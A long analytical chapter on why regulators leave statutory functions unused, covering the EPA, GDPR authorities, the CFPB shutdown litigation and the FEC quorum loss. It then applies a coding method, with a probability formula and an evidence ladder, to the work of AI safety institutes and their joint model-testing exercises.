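EPA's later record fits the idea of competing tasks reasonably well. In 1994, GAO found that EPA reviewed new chemicals on time. The 2016 amendment then added deadlines for existing chemicals, and in 2023 GAO reported that EPA typically met the 90-day limit for new ones less than 10% of the time. Competition for the same scientists could explain the decline, but the amendment also made each new-chemical review harder by requiring a formal decision on the risk before a company could start manufacturing.

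The simple model leaves out a lot, including the reasons people take these jobs. A toxicologist who joined the toy agency to protect children may work hard on standards regardless of what the minister counts. A higher *b2* could represent this commitment, but outsiders can't observe it directly, so using it to account for every exception wouldn't explain much. Holmström and Milgrom's full model allows for some of this commitment, since its workers willingly do a certain amount on a flat salary. In *Principled Agents*, John DiIulio (1994) described US federal prison staff who went well beyond what their superiors could reward or monitor.

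Staff who are committed to their profession may still neglect some of their agency's functions. If most of them are engineers who take pride in inspections, they may look down on writing leaflets, which is close to what Wilson meant by a culture built around critical tasks. The model also treats the agency as one person with one set of rewards, although a legislature, a minister and a judge may want different things from it.

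### Money, staff and procedure

Agencies most readily cite a shortage of money, and this explanation is often at least partly true. Europe's data protection authorities are a good test of it because they all enforce the same law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with very different results.

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every data protection authority the same ten corrective powers, including warnings, reprimands, orders to correct or erase data, bans on processing, and fines. Authorities must handle complaints, but they usually don't have to use any particular corrective power. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank had already disciplined the employee, and the court held that the authority did not have to impose a fine or any other corrective measure if it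 wasn't needed to put things right.

The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) says that data protection authorities receive over 100,000 complaints a year. They had imposed more than 6,680 fines since 2018, worth about €4.2 billion in total. A few very large fines account for much of the money, so the total is a poor guide to how often an ordinary complaint leads to a fine.

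The privacy group noyb, which brings many complaints itself, estimated in January 2025 from data protection authorities' own statistics that 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 had ended in a fine. The remaining cases weren't all breaches that went unpunished, because some complaints are unfounded, some were still open, and one investigation can deal with hundreds of complaints about the same company. Still, a lack of breaches is unlikely to explain the low rate. In an earlier noyb survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals, 74% thought that an authority visiting an average company would find relevant violations.

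For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff at the data protection authorities in all 27 member states. The staff said they had too few people for the work and particular trouble hiring technical experts, whom private companies can pay more. Because the authorities must deal with complaints, including many trivial ones, they had less time for investigations on their own initiative. So part of what looks like a shortage of money is also a problem of competing tasks, since complaints that need answers displace slower work that nobody has requested. The interviewees had a reason to want larger budgets, though they came from every member state.

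The authorities also object to treating fines as the measure of enforcement. Suppose a shop ignores a customer's request for a copy of her data, then sends it within two weeks of being contacted by an official. The authorities consider this amicable resolution a form of enforcement too, and think it works partly because a fine is possible, as in the enforcement pyramid. The Commission counted more than 20,000 complaints that ended this way. Under Irish law, a complaint that the parties settle amicably counts as withdrawn, so a coder who looked only at formal decisions would miss it.

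This reply is fair for the customer who wanted her data, but weaker if the shop goes on ignoring other customers. A settlement between two parties needn't change the shop's practices, and it gives other companies no published decision to learn from. Coders should therefore record amicable resolutions as a separate activity and check whether complaints about the same companies recur.

A larger budget does not always lead to more enforcement. In 2022, by the Commission's figures, Spain's authority received about 15,000 complaints and issued 774 decisions with a corrective measure. The Dutch authority received about 13,000 complaints and issued 17 such decisions, despite having a larger budget. Procedure probably accounts for some of the difference. Under Spanish law, a company can reduce its fine by admitting liability and paying early, which makes small cases quick to close. The two authorities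 may also have chosen different priorities.

Procedure matters even more in cross-border cases. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead, and the others can object to its draft decision. Ireland leads on many of the largest technology companies. In 2023 it fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The Irish authority had investigated the case and drafted an order to suspend the transfers, but had not proposed a fine. Other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board, in which all of them sit, told Ireland to impose one. Ireland had left out the fine because it considered one disproportionate, though its critics suspected a worse motive. A lack of staff can't explain the decision, since Ireland had already done the investigation.

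### Industry influence and concern for reputation

Those critics usually suspect capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), use the word for regulation that industry has deliberately and repeatedly steered away from the public interest and towards its own. They complain that people diagnose it too easily. A convincing case needs an account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry's efforts caused the move. A diary full of meetings with lobbyists shows that companies had access, which an agency may have to grant if it needs their data.

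By this standard, the asbestos case is poor evidence of capture. Industry defeated the ban by suing the agency, which had spent ten years trying to impose it. A stronger sign of capture would be a regulator that avoided cases against firms with friends in the agency, even when it had good evidence and an easy legal route.

Concern for reputation also affects which functions a regulator uses. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Carpenter argues that much of the agency's power came from its standing with doctors, scientists, companies and politicians, and that protecting this standing shaped its decisions. Deaths from a drug the FDA has approved are widely publicised, while few of the people harmed by a delay in approving a drug ever know it. Concern for its reputation therefore made the FDA readier to use its power to withhold approval.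 At another agency, the embarrassing mistake might be a lost court case, and the same concern would make officials reluctant to act. Predicting which functions an agency will neglect therefore requires knowing which mistakes its audiences notice.

EPA's behaviour after 1991 looks like that of an agency avoiding a second public defeat, but an agency that had no money or faced an impossible legal test might well have behaved the same way. In 1998, for example, EPA joined industry and environmental groups in starting a program under which companies volunteered basic data on about 2,800 chemicals they made or imported in large amounts. Telling the three explanations apart requires evidence about which cases an agency avoids and what happens when its circumstances change.

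| Cause | Cases the agency avoids | Likely effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of resources | Slow and expensive ones, whichever firm is involved | It uses the function more |
| Costly legal test | Those that depend on the difficult finding | Some more use, at a high cost per case |
| Competing tasks | Those whose results are hard to measure | Mostly more of the favoured task, unless the money is ring-fenced |
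| Industry influence | Those against well-connected firms, even easy ones | Little change |
| Concern for reputation | Those that could end in a public failure | More preparation and safer cases |

Budgets rarely change without other things changing too, so what an agency does after a budget change can suggest why it leaves functions unused but can't prove it. Industry influence can also look like a shortage of resources if companies persuade legislators to keep the agency underfunded. A coder should therefore look at who lobbied over the budget as well as what the agency did with it.

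EPA's slow reviews of new chemicals show that people can disagree about the effects of a shortage even when it clearly exists. EPA blamed the delays on a lack of staff and money. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reports that GAO investigated and sided with chemical manufacturers, who blamed the lack of a standardized review process. Both explanations could be right, and both EPA officials and companies waiting to sell a chemical have a stake in the answer. If EPA filled its vacancies and each review still took as long, GAO's explanation would be more plausible. As of June 2026, the backlog was 571 submissions, 13 fewer than in January.

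## When political leaders stop an agency's work, and what courts require

A government can stop an agency's work without changing its remit. A new minister who dislikes the toy agency could tell its inspectors to stay at home, dismiss them, decline to ask for next year's money, or leave the agency's board with too few members to vote. The law would still require the agency to inspect every registered factory, but a coder would find no inspections.

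When an agency shows no activity on a function in its remit, a political instruction is often easier to identify as the cause than a shortage of money or a fear of losing in court, because somebody usually has to write the instruction down. The instruction may cover a single function, like the US order to stop [publishing assessments of AI models](#), or nearly everything an agency does, as in one recent American case.

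### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in February 2025

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to protect people who use loans, credit cards and other financial products. In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reproduced the emails that stopped the bureau's work.

President Trump fired the bureau's director on January 31, 2025. Three days later the acting director, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, told staff not to issue rules, start or settle enforcement actions, or publish research. Russell Vought, the president's budget director, took over from Bessent on February 7. The next day he extended the freeze, telling staff to drop pending investigations and stop all supervision, which means examining firms to see whether they obey the law. Both men exempted work that the law required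 or the acting director approved.

On Monday, February 10, Vought sent another email, this time without the exemption for legally required work. "Please do not perform any work tasks," he wrote. Anyone with an urgent matter needed written approval.

Over the next few days the bureau fired about 85 probationary employees and 130 on fixed terms. Its chief legal officer ordered the cancellation of 102 contracts for enforcement, 16 for supervision and 20 for handling consumers' complaints. Officials also prepared to dismiss about 1,175 more people, which would have left only a minimal staff. A member of the team preparing the dismissals testified that the chief operating officer had told colleagues "there would no longer be a CFPB". The staff union had already sued, and on February 14, the day the dismissal notices were due to go out, the two sides agreed to a court order that blocked them.

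On March 2, the day before a hearing, the chief legal officer told all staff that they should be doing any work the law required and didn't need permission for it. Judge Amy Berman Jackson allowed that the message might be a belated but genuine correction, but thought it more likely "a charade for the Court's benefit".

### What the statute requires, and what continued

Jackson distinguishes the offices, research and reports that the statute requires from rulemaking, enforcement and supervision, which she describes as authority that Congress gave the bureau. The table compares this list with her opinion's evidence about the first month.

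| Function | Status in the opinion | Position in February and early March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and respond to complaints through a phone line, website and database | Required | Database stayed online, but on March 3 it had no new data since February 22; staff on escalated cases were idle in late February |
| Help borrowers with private student loans through an ombudsman | Required | Bureau fired the ombudsman on February 13 |
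| Research markets and risks to consumers | Required | Stopped on February 10; a manager told researchers to resume required work on February 28 |
| Publish data on lending patterns | Required | Officials kept the mortgage data system running |
| Maintain a Consumer Advisory Board | Required | According to testimony, the White House had ordered the bureau to cancel its advisory boards |
| Maintain units for fair lending, financial education, military families, older people and underserved consumers | Required | Stopped on February 10; the March 2 message told staff to do any required work |
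| Report to Congress and testify | Required | Stopped on February 10; the March 2 message covered this too |
| Make rules | Authorized | Frozen from February 3 |
| Investigate firms and take them to court | Authorized | No new enforcement actions from February 3; pending investigations halted on February 8 |
| Examine firms | Authorized | Halted on February 8; managers kept the halt in place after March 2 |

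One task restarted within hours. On the afternoon of February 10, the head of research told the chief legal officer that his staff had stopped work on the average prime offer rate, a benchmark lenders use to tell whether a mortgage counts as high-priced. The chief legal officer exempted that work by the evening. Lenders also needed the figure, which may help explain the quick exemption.

Other work resumed, but the chief financial officer would reactivate a contract only if the bureau could not meet a statutory requirement at all without it. A contract that only helped staff do required work better did not qualify. In effect, officials limited the bureau to its mandatory functions, which Congress had written as a minimum.

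A coder might also disagree with the opinion's classification of supervision. For payday lenders and some other nonbank firms, the statute says the bureau "shall require reports and conduct examinations on a periodic basis". That sounds mandatory, although "periodic" sets no deadline.

Much less is known about how the functions fared afterwards. *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (Sweet, June 2026) described the bureau as largely inoperable since Trump's return, with much of its recent activity aimed at undoing earlier work. Coders need to be careful with such activity, because an agency that repeals ten rules has used its rulemaking function ten times, and a simple count could make it look busier than an agency that left them alone.

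### What a court can order

US law treats an agency's choice not to enforce very differently from its failure to carry out a specific duty. The leading case on enforcement is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution in Texas and Oklahoma had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a use it had never approved. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued.

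The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to pursue a violation. In deciding whether to act, an agency has to consider whether it would win, whether the case fits its priorities and whether it has the resources. Judges are poorly placed to second-guess those decisions. The Court also noted that an agency that declines to act usually isn't using its coercive power against anyone, so people have less need of a court's protection.

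Congress can override the presumption by specifying in a statute when the agency must enforce. The Court left open what should happen if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abdicating its responsibilities.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles ruin land in Utah that Congress had told it to keep suitable for protection as wilderness. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld", but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this covers only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. The agency had to protect the land but could decide how, so the groups could not use this provision to enforce the duty.

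The groups also pointed to the agency's own land use plan, in which the agency said it would monitor vehicles in one area. The Court held that this was not a binding commitment. A coder should therefore be wary of equating "will" in an agency's strategy with "shall" in a statute.

The two cases apply to different parts of the toy agency's founding act. If the agency misses the three-year deadline for inspecting a factory, a court could order an inspection under *Norton*, though it couldn't tell the inspectors what to conclude. Under *Heckler*, courts normally couldn't review a decision not to recall a particular toy. The duty to have regard to small manufacturers is mandatory but too general for a court to enforce separately. Mandatory wording thus matters in court as well as [in rates of rulemaking](#), but mostly when Congress uses it to require something specific.

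Courts have occasionally ordered an agency to resume work that a president opposed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut down its review of a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, although a statute required it to decide on the application and it still had about $11 million for the work. In *In re Aiken County* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ordered the commission to resume the review and held that disagreement with a statute does not justify ignoring its requirements. One judge dissented because the money was too little to finish the review. The commission later completed its safety evaluation, but much work remained before it could decide on the site.

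Courts can enforce even a specific duty only if someone is entitled to sue over it. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states argued that immigration law required officials to arrest certain people, because it used the word "shall", and that the government was arresting too few of them. The Supreme Court held that the states had no standing. It added that the answer might be different if the government had wholly abandoned its statutory responsibilities, but it did not decide that question.

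### The lawsuit over the bureau

The CFPB litigation comes close to that extreme case. The government relied on *Norton* to argue that the union and its allies were challenging the management of a whole agency instead of a discrete action. It said Vought's February 8 email imposed the sort of pause that new presidents of both parties routinely order.

Jackson mostly avoided the argument about pauses. She said her order did not concern the February 8 email. The February 10 email was a discrete decision with immediate legal consequences, since the bureau cited it to justify firing people. On March 28, 2025, she barred the bureau from enforcing the stop-work order, dismissing staff without individual cause or destroying data. She also told it to reinstate the employees it had fired and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Plans to Shut Down CFPB, Delete Data Halted by Judge*, to restore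 its complaint system.

The next dispute was about how many employees the bureau needed to perform its statutory duties. On April 11, an appeals court let it dismiss employees if a "particularized assessment" showed that it could perform those duties without them. Clearinghouse's case summary, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*, reports that the bureau then announced plans to dismiss more than 1,400 people, over 90% of its staff. Jackson suspended the plan a week after the appeals court ruled, citing signs that officials had worked towards a target number and had apparently not consulted the heads of the offices required by statute. On April 28, the appeals court restored the ban on mass dismissals while it considered the case.

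In August 2025 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the government and vacated the injunction in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025). The majority said that some of the plaintiffs' claims belonged in the separate system for federal employment disputes. It said the rest failed because the plaintiffs were attacking an abstract decision inferred from many separate acts. Under their theory, the majority reasoned, judges would have to work out "what resources an agency needs to perform its broad statutory functions". Judge Pillard argued in dissent that courts can't be powerless to stop a president from abolishing agencies that Congress created.

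The full appeals court threw out the panel's ruling in December 2025 and agreed to hear the case again. In March 2026 the government proposed a smaller cut. Reuters put it at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* put it at around half of the remaining staff. The two figures may be based on different starting totals.

In June the appeals court sent the case back to Jackson without a deadline and refused to let the cuts begin, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). The court therefore seems to have left open whether judges can review the closure of an agency when it is carried out in many small steps. The bureau could still shrink without dismissing anyone, because in May it said it would reassign all staff to its Washington headquarters, which Reuters thought likely to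 drive resignations.

The dispute also covered the CFPB's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead of annual votes in Congress. In February 2025 Vought told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau can request from 12% to 6.5% of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, but kept the bureau's functions in law. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve had no "combined earnings" for the bureau to draw on, and the government warned that the bureau would run out of money in early 2026. On December 30 Jackson rejected the department's reading of the law and, Clearinghouse reports, held that unilaterally declining to request funds violated her injunction.

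Lowering the cap on an agency's funding and refusing to ask for the money both reduce its budget and look alike in the accounts, but they are constitutionally quite different. Members of Congress voted on the lower cap, and voters can hold them to account for it, but Congress did not vote on the refusal.

By late 2026 the bureau's future depended largely on its vacant directorship, which was protecting staff from layoffs. In July, a court approved an agreement between the bureau and the union to freeze layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). Trump had nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive and former deputy director of the bureau. A Senate committee approved him by 13 votes to 11 in September, and the administration said it had paused its plans for mass dismissals so that he could consider them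 (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026). In early December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still urging senators to support him (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026).

### The Federal Election Commission without a quorum

At the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the rules on money in US federal elections, empty seats had the opposite effect. The commission has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Its most important decisions need four votes so that neither party can use the agency against the other.

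A Republican commissioner resigned in January 2025. Trump then dismissed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat whose term had expired years earlier but who had lawfully stayed on because nobody had replaced her. She disputed his power to do so. Another Republican left at the end of April, leaving the commission with three members. A further departure in October left two, so the commission would need at least two new members to have four votes again.

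The Federal Election Campaign Act makes it fairly easy to see what such a commission can still do.

| Function | Four votes needed? | Without a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Receive and publish campaign finance reports | No | Staff carry on |
| Answer campaigns' informal questions | No | Staff carry on |
| Register complaints, notify the accused and collect their replies | No | Staff carry on |
| Open an investigation into a complaint | Yes | Stops |
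| Find probable cause and approve a lawsuit | Yes | Stops |
| Begin an audit of a political committee | Yes | Stops |
| Issue a formal advisory opinion | Yes | Stops |
| Make or change rules | Yes | Stops |

Staff can therefore receive complaints and prepare them for a decision, but no complaint can lead to a new investigation. The number of complaints received is a poor measure of enforcement because it can stay high while the number that commissioners resolve falls to zero. A coder should follow each complaint to its last recorded step and note the complaint's age. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a long enough delay can end a case without anyone deciding to drop it.

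Advisory opinions are hard to classify as mandatory or permissive. Under the statute, the commission "shall" issue one within 60 days of a complete request, and a campaign that relies on it in good faith is safe from penalties. *Norton* would let a court enforce a discrete duty like this. But three commissioners can't lawfully issue the opinion, and a judge can't appoint a fourth. The coder should record the function as mandatory and blocked, with the date on which the quorum ended.

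The act lets someone who has filed a complaint sue the commission if it hasn't acted within 120 days. If a judge finds the delay unlawful and the commission still doesn't act within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged offender directly. This helps well-funded campaign groups more than ordinary voters, and it doesn't help a campaign that wants a new rule.

The FEC had also lost its quorum in 2008 and twice between 2019 and 2020. Presidents and senators have often been slow to fill its seats, so losing a quorum doesn't by itself prove that anyone set out to disable the agency. But Weintraub's dismissal did determine the timing, because the commission would still have had four members in May 2025 if she had stayed.

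### Should elected leaders be able to stop the work?

There is a good democratic case for letting a new president redirect an agency, because voters elect the president but not the staff. If career officials could insist on finishing every investigation that the last administration began, an election would change much less than voters expect. Somebody also has to set priorities, since no agency can pursue every violation, and a president can at least lose the next election over them. The panel that ruled for the government in August 2025 also worried that judges would end up running agencies if they had to decide how many staff each one needs.

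The argument against letting a president stop an agency's work also appeals to democracy. Repealing a law takes a vote in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. A president who can stop the agency's work by email gets much the same result without a vote. If Congress then passed a law ordering the agency back to work, the president could veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. A majority large enough to create the agency might therefore be too small to keep it open.

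The two sides disagree less about priorities than this suggests. Few people deny that a new director may bring fewer cases against payday lenders, or claim that a director may ignore a duty to report to Congress. Vought's February 8 email exempted legally required work, so it is fairly easy to defend as a choice of priorities, except perhaps for its complete halt to examinations. The February 10 email is much harder to defend because it stopped the required work as well.

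Adequate staffing is hard to define because the statute lists offices but doesn't say how many people should work in them. Some CFPB staff said executives had described a plan to keep only five positions required by law, with the bureau existing in name only. A one-person office might satisfy the wording of the statute while doing almost none of the work. The appeals court's "particularized assessment" was a sensible attempt to address this without letting judges pick a number. Officials were to match people to duties, which is close to what a coder does when comparing a remit with an activity record. The attempt failed within days, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on whether a court could check the officials' answers.

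Emptying an agency doesn't repeal any law. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), a restaurant that refused to serve Black customers argued that the 1872 and 1873 laws against doing so had lapsed because nobody had enforced them for decades. The Supreme Court held that they were still in force. A later president could likewise revive the CFPB's functions without new legislation. But enforcing the restaurant laws required only a prosecutor, while reviving the CFPB would require examiners, complaint records and working computers. Jackson blocked the dismissals largely because she thought the agency would be impossible to rebuild once it had lost all of these.

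## Applying the comparison to AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. Most of these institutes have no power to compel companies. A coder can list their functions and log their work as for the toy agency, but has to interpret the results differently.

### New bodies without powers

An institute's remit usually consists of policy documents, such as a strategy, a ministerial speech or a web page, which officials can rewrite without asking a legislature. In December 2025, for example, the governments in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and changed the network's mandate and name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The network's functions therefore need start and end dates, as Ofgem's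 do.

Officials also rewrite descriptions of past work. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, February 2025) is a web page about one of the network's joint tests. The page now uses the network's new name, which governments adopted ten months after the test. The department presumably changed the name when it updated the page in June 2026. The change is harmless, but it shows why coders should save dated copies of the pages they rely on.

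Coders also need to read the wording of policy documents carefully. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the US institute's first strategy, which announced a range of projects, "some of which may seek to" test advanced models before release. In a statute, "may" gives an agency permission, but here it only meant that the institute had not decided, so the coder should record the testing as a plan. The coder should also record what an institute has ruled out. Japan's institute announced that it would not do research and development, so a shortage of research papers would not be a gap between its remit and its work.

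Institutes without legal powers need a company's consent to test an unreleased model, so coders should count the models an institute asked to test as well as those it tested. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government helps institutes negotiate, because companies that refuse may face stricter rules later.

Even when a test goes ahead, the results may stay confidential. Araujo and colleagues found some evidence that the US institute had begun work on evaluations, but that evidence came from Anthropic's announcement of a new Claude model. The institute had published no account of the work. Developers' announcements are therefore worth searching, although developers choose which tests to mention.

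### What silence means in the first few years

An institute may also have left a function unused because it has not needed it yet. Suppose an institute's remit includes issuing emergency warnings about dangerous models, and an occasion for one arises once every five years on average. The chance of an occasion in any given month is then about 1 in 60, and the chance of none in 36 months is (59/60)^36, or 54.6%. Dividing the time into ever smaller pieces leads to the exact formula:

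chance of no occasion = e^(−t/g)

Here *t* is the length of the record and *g* is the average gap between occasions, both in years. With *t* = 3 and *g* = 5, the chance is e^(−0.6), or about 55%, so even an institute that would respond to every occasion is more likely than not to issue no warnings in its first three years.

The chance falls to 5% when *t* equals *g* times the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. The record must therefore be about three times as long as the average gap, or fifteen years in this case.

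| Average gap between occasions | Chance of none in three years | Years until the chance falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 5% | 3 |
| 2 years | 22% | 6 |
| 5 years | 55% | 15 |
| 10 years | 74% | 30 |

A new institute therefore has a good excuse for not having performed rarely needed functions, but this excuse is weak for routine work. Developers release new models many times a year, so if an institute promised to publish tests of them and had published none after three years, a lack of models to test would not explain it.

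To estimate the chance that the institute would act if it had to, a coder needs both the 55% and an opinion about the institute formed before looking at the record. Suppose the coder starts with a 50% belief that the institute would never issue a warning, whatever happened. Three silent years should raise that to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55), or about 65%, so they are only weak evidence of a dormant function. Fifteen silent years would raise it to about 95%.

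The formula assumes that occasions arise at a steady rate, which is doubtful for AI because the systems are changing quickly. If the rate changes, the coder can add up the expected number of occasions in each year and use the total in place of *t/g*. With 0.1 expected in the first year, 0.4 in the second and 1 in the third, the total is 1.5, and the chance of no occasions is e^(−1.5), or 22%. The yearly numbers are hard to estimate, so the coder should show how the answer changes with other guesses.

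Combining institutes may do little to make up for the short record, because the same event can be an occasion for several of them to issue a warning. Five institutes with three years each have fifteen years between them, and if their occasions were independent, the chance that none had issued a warning would be only 5%. But a dangerous model from one large American developer would be an occasion for all five at once. If most occasions are shared in this way, the combined record contains little more information than a single institute's three years.

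### A ladder for coding functions

Because the institutes have such a short record, classifying each function as used or unused discards a lot of information. A five-level scale distinguishes an institute that has hired twelve people to test models from one that has only issued a press release.

| Rung | Evidence to look for | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A dated official document that names the function | A journalist's guess about what the institute will do |
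| Staffed | People in post, or money spent on the function | Vacant posts, or a budget promised for later years |
| Begun | A dated sign of work under way, preferably from someone outside the institute | A statement that work will start soon |
| Published | A report, tool, dataset or guideline that outsiders can read | A summary of results that nobody outside can see |
| Used by someone in a decision | A named decision, with evidence that the decision-maker relied on the work | Praise, downloads or a mention in a speech |

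The first two rungs describe intentions and inputs. Recorded activity, as used in the coverage formula, starts at "begun".

A function can reach a higher rung without reaching every rung below it. For example, an institute might test a model in confidence and persuade its developer to delay the release, which would reach the top rung without reaching "published". Marking each rung "yes", "no" or "unknown", with a date and a source, is therefore safer than giving each function a single score. The dates also let a coder record when a function drops to a lower rung, for example if the whole testing team leaves.

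Suppose an institute has announced six functions, begun four and published work on two, one of which has influenced a decision. Its coverage is 67% if the coder counts every function it has begun, 33% if the coder counts only those with published work, and 17% if the work must also have influenced a decision. A supporter could quote the 67% and a critic the 17%, so the coder should publish all three figures.

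The top rung is the hardest to establish, because ministers and companies seldom explain exactly what changed their minds. It also doesn't measure quality, since a company might rely on a badly designed test or ignore an excellent one.

### The field in October 2024

Araujo, Fort and Guest's policy brief is a useful early survey of these bodies. It covers seven jurisdictions and concentrates on a "first wave" of institutes in the UK, the US and Japan. The brief describes these three as technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. The UK institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan's funding was unclear.

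The brief groups their work into three core functions:

- Research covers technical studies of what AI systems can do and how to make them safer.
- Standards work produces guidelines and procedures for companies and others to follow.
- Cooperation links governments, companies and researchers, including across borders.

Evaluations, meaning tests of a model's behaviour and capabilities, are central to the institutes' work on research, standards and cooperation. An institute can use the same test to learn about a model, to develop a standard procedure and to share methods with another government. If a coder's list has rows for research, standards, cooperation and evaluations, one test could therefore be counted in all four. It works better to record tests only under evaluations and reserve the other rows for work that leaves its own record, such as a guideline or a joint exercise.

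Araujo and colleagues' table on evaluations, headed "Work or plans", mixes kinds of evidence that the ladder separates. The UK entry describes tests that the institute had carried out, the US entry lists intentions, and the Japanese entry comes from a description of the institute's role.

| Institute | What the brief reports on evaluations | Highest rung shown |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Tests of help with cyberattacks, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, autonomous action and resistance to misuse; a free testing tool called Inspect | Published |
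| US | Plans to develop tests and to assess models before release; some evidence of a start | Begun, on thin evidence |
| Japan | A role in examining evaluation methods and creating standards | Announced |

Araujo and colleagues concluded that only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations, though a quick look at the table might suggest that all three institutes were testing models. That conclusion applies only to evaluations. By July 2024 the US institute had published draft guidance on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models, so its guidance work already counted as "published".

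The brief also covered newer bodies. Singapore had given an existing research center the role of a safety institute, but there was too little information to tell whether its work had changed. Canada had promised C$50 million but issued no public updates. A promise of money counts only as an announcement, so Canada was on the lowest rung.

Araujo and colleagues expected the UK and US to develop new tests and Japan to adopt tests from its partners. They thought the EU and Canada were also unlikely to work at the frontier of evaluations, except through partnerships with the UK and the US. Those predictions were reasonable given the budgets and the companies' locations, but smaller institutes soon became more active than readers of the brief might have expected.

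### Joint tests by Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea

The clearest evidence of that activity comes from the international network. Governments founded it in November 2024, a month after the brief appeared, and its members ran their first joint testing exercise that same month. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

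In the next exercise, in February 2025, institutes tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, and Canada and South Korea took part. Smaller institutes may have had so much to contribute partly because even a well-funded British team needs someone who can tell whether a model has given a dangerous answer in Japanese or Korean.

A third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The UK, Singapore and Japan again led it. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the exercise's subjects. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) names participants from every member except the United States, though its list may not be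 complete.

| Institute | Position in October 2024 | Language tests, February 2025 | Agent tests, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Planned to examine evaluation methods and create standards | Co-led | Co-led |
| Singapore | Too little information to classify | Co-led | Co-led |
| Canada | Had money promised but no public updates | Took part | Took part |
| South Korea | Not among the seven jurisdictions | Took part | Took part |

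All four institutes had therefore reached "published" for joint testing by July 2025, with Canada and South Korea starting from a very low base. Japan's part is the most interesting, because its institute had said that it would not do research and development but then took a leading role in two exercises. "Adopts other institutes' tests" would therefore be a poor summary of what it did. Its role doesn't necessarily contradict its earlier statement, since its description of itself already included examining evaluation methods.

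Joint work makes it hard to tell how much each institute contributed. "Took part" could mean running thousands of tests or checking a few translations. Accounts published by individual countries sometimes help. Australia's page on the language tests, for instance, credits researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. A coder should log each exercise once for the network and record each member's role under cooperation, so that one report isn't counted as nine or ten national publications.

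The joint exercises establish only the minimum that each institute does. They can't show how much research or standards work the four do at home, so a coder should mark those functions "unknown" until someone has searched the institutes' own publications, in Japanese and Korean as well as English. Marking them "announced" before then would imply that someone had looked for the work and found none.

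There is also little sign that anyone outside the network has used the results to make a decision. According to UK AISI, the agent tests built on lessons from the first two exercises, so the institutes had at least used their own work. That is normal in research and too weak for the top rung. Better evidence would be a ministry refusing to buy an AI system because of the tests, or a developer changing a model's safeguards in a language where the tests had found a weakness.

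### From joint tests to shared guidance

At the San Diego meeting in December 2025, network members and industry representatives discussed best practices for automated evaluations, in which software runs the tests and often grades the answers. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The new name drops the word "safety". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science behind AI evaluation.

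The members' accounts of this work differ in emphasis. NIST (2026), the US center's parent body, wrote in February that the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected many of the center's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. It added that the center would continue to advocate for American interests in the network. UK AISI (2026) presents the network's work as a way to build trust in AI and encourage people to adopt it. Neither account is a good basis for deciding which member wrote which part.

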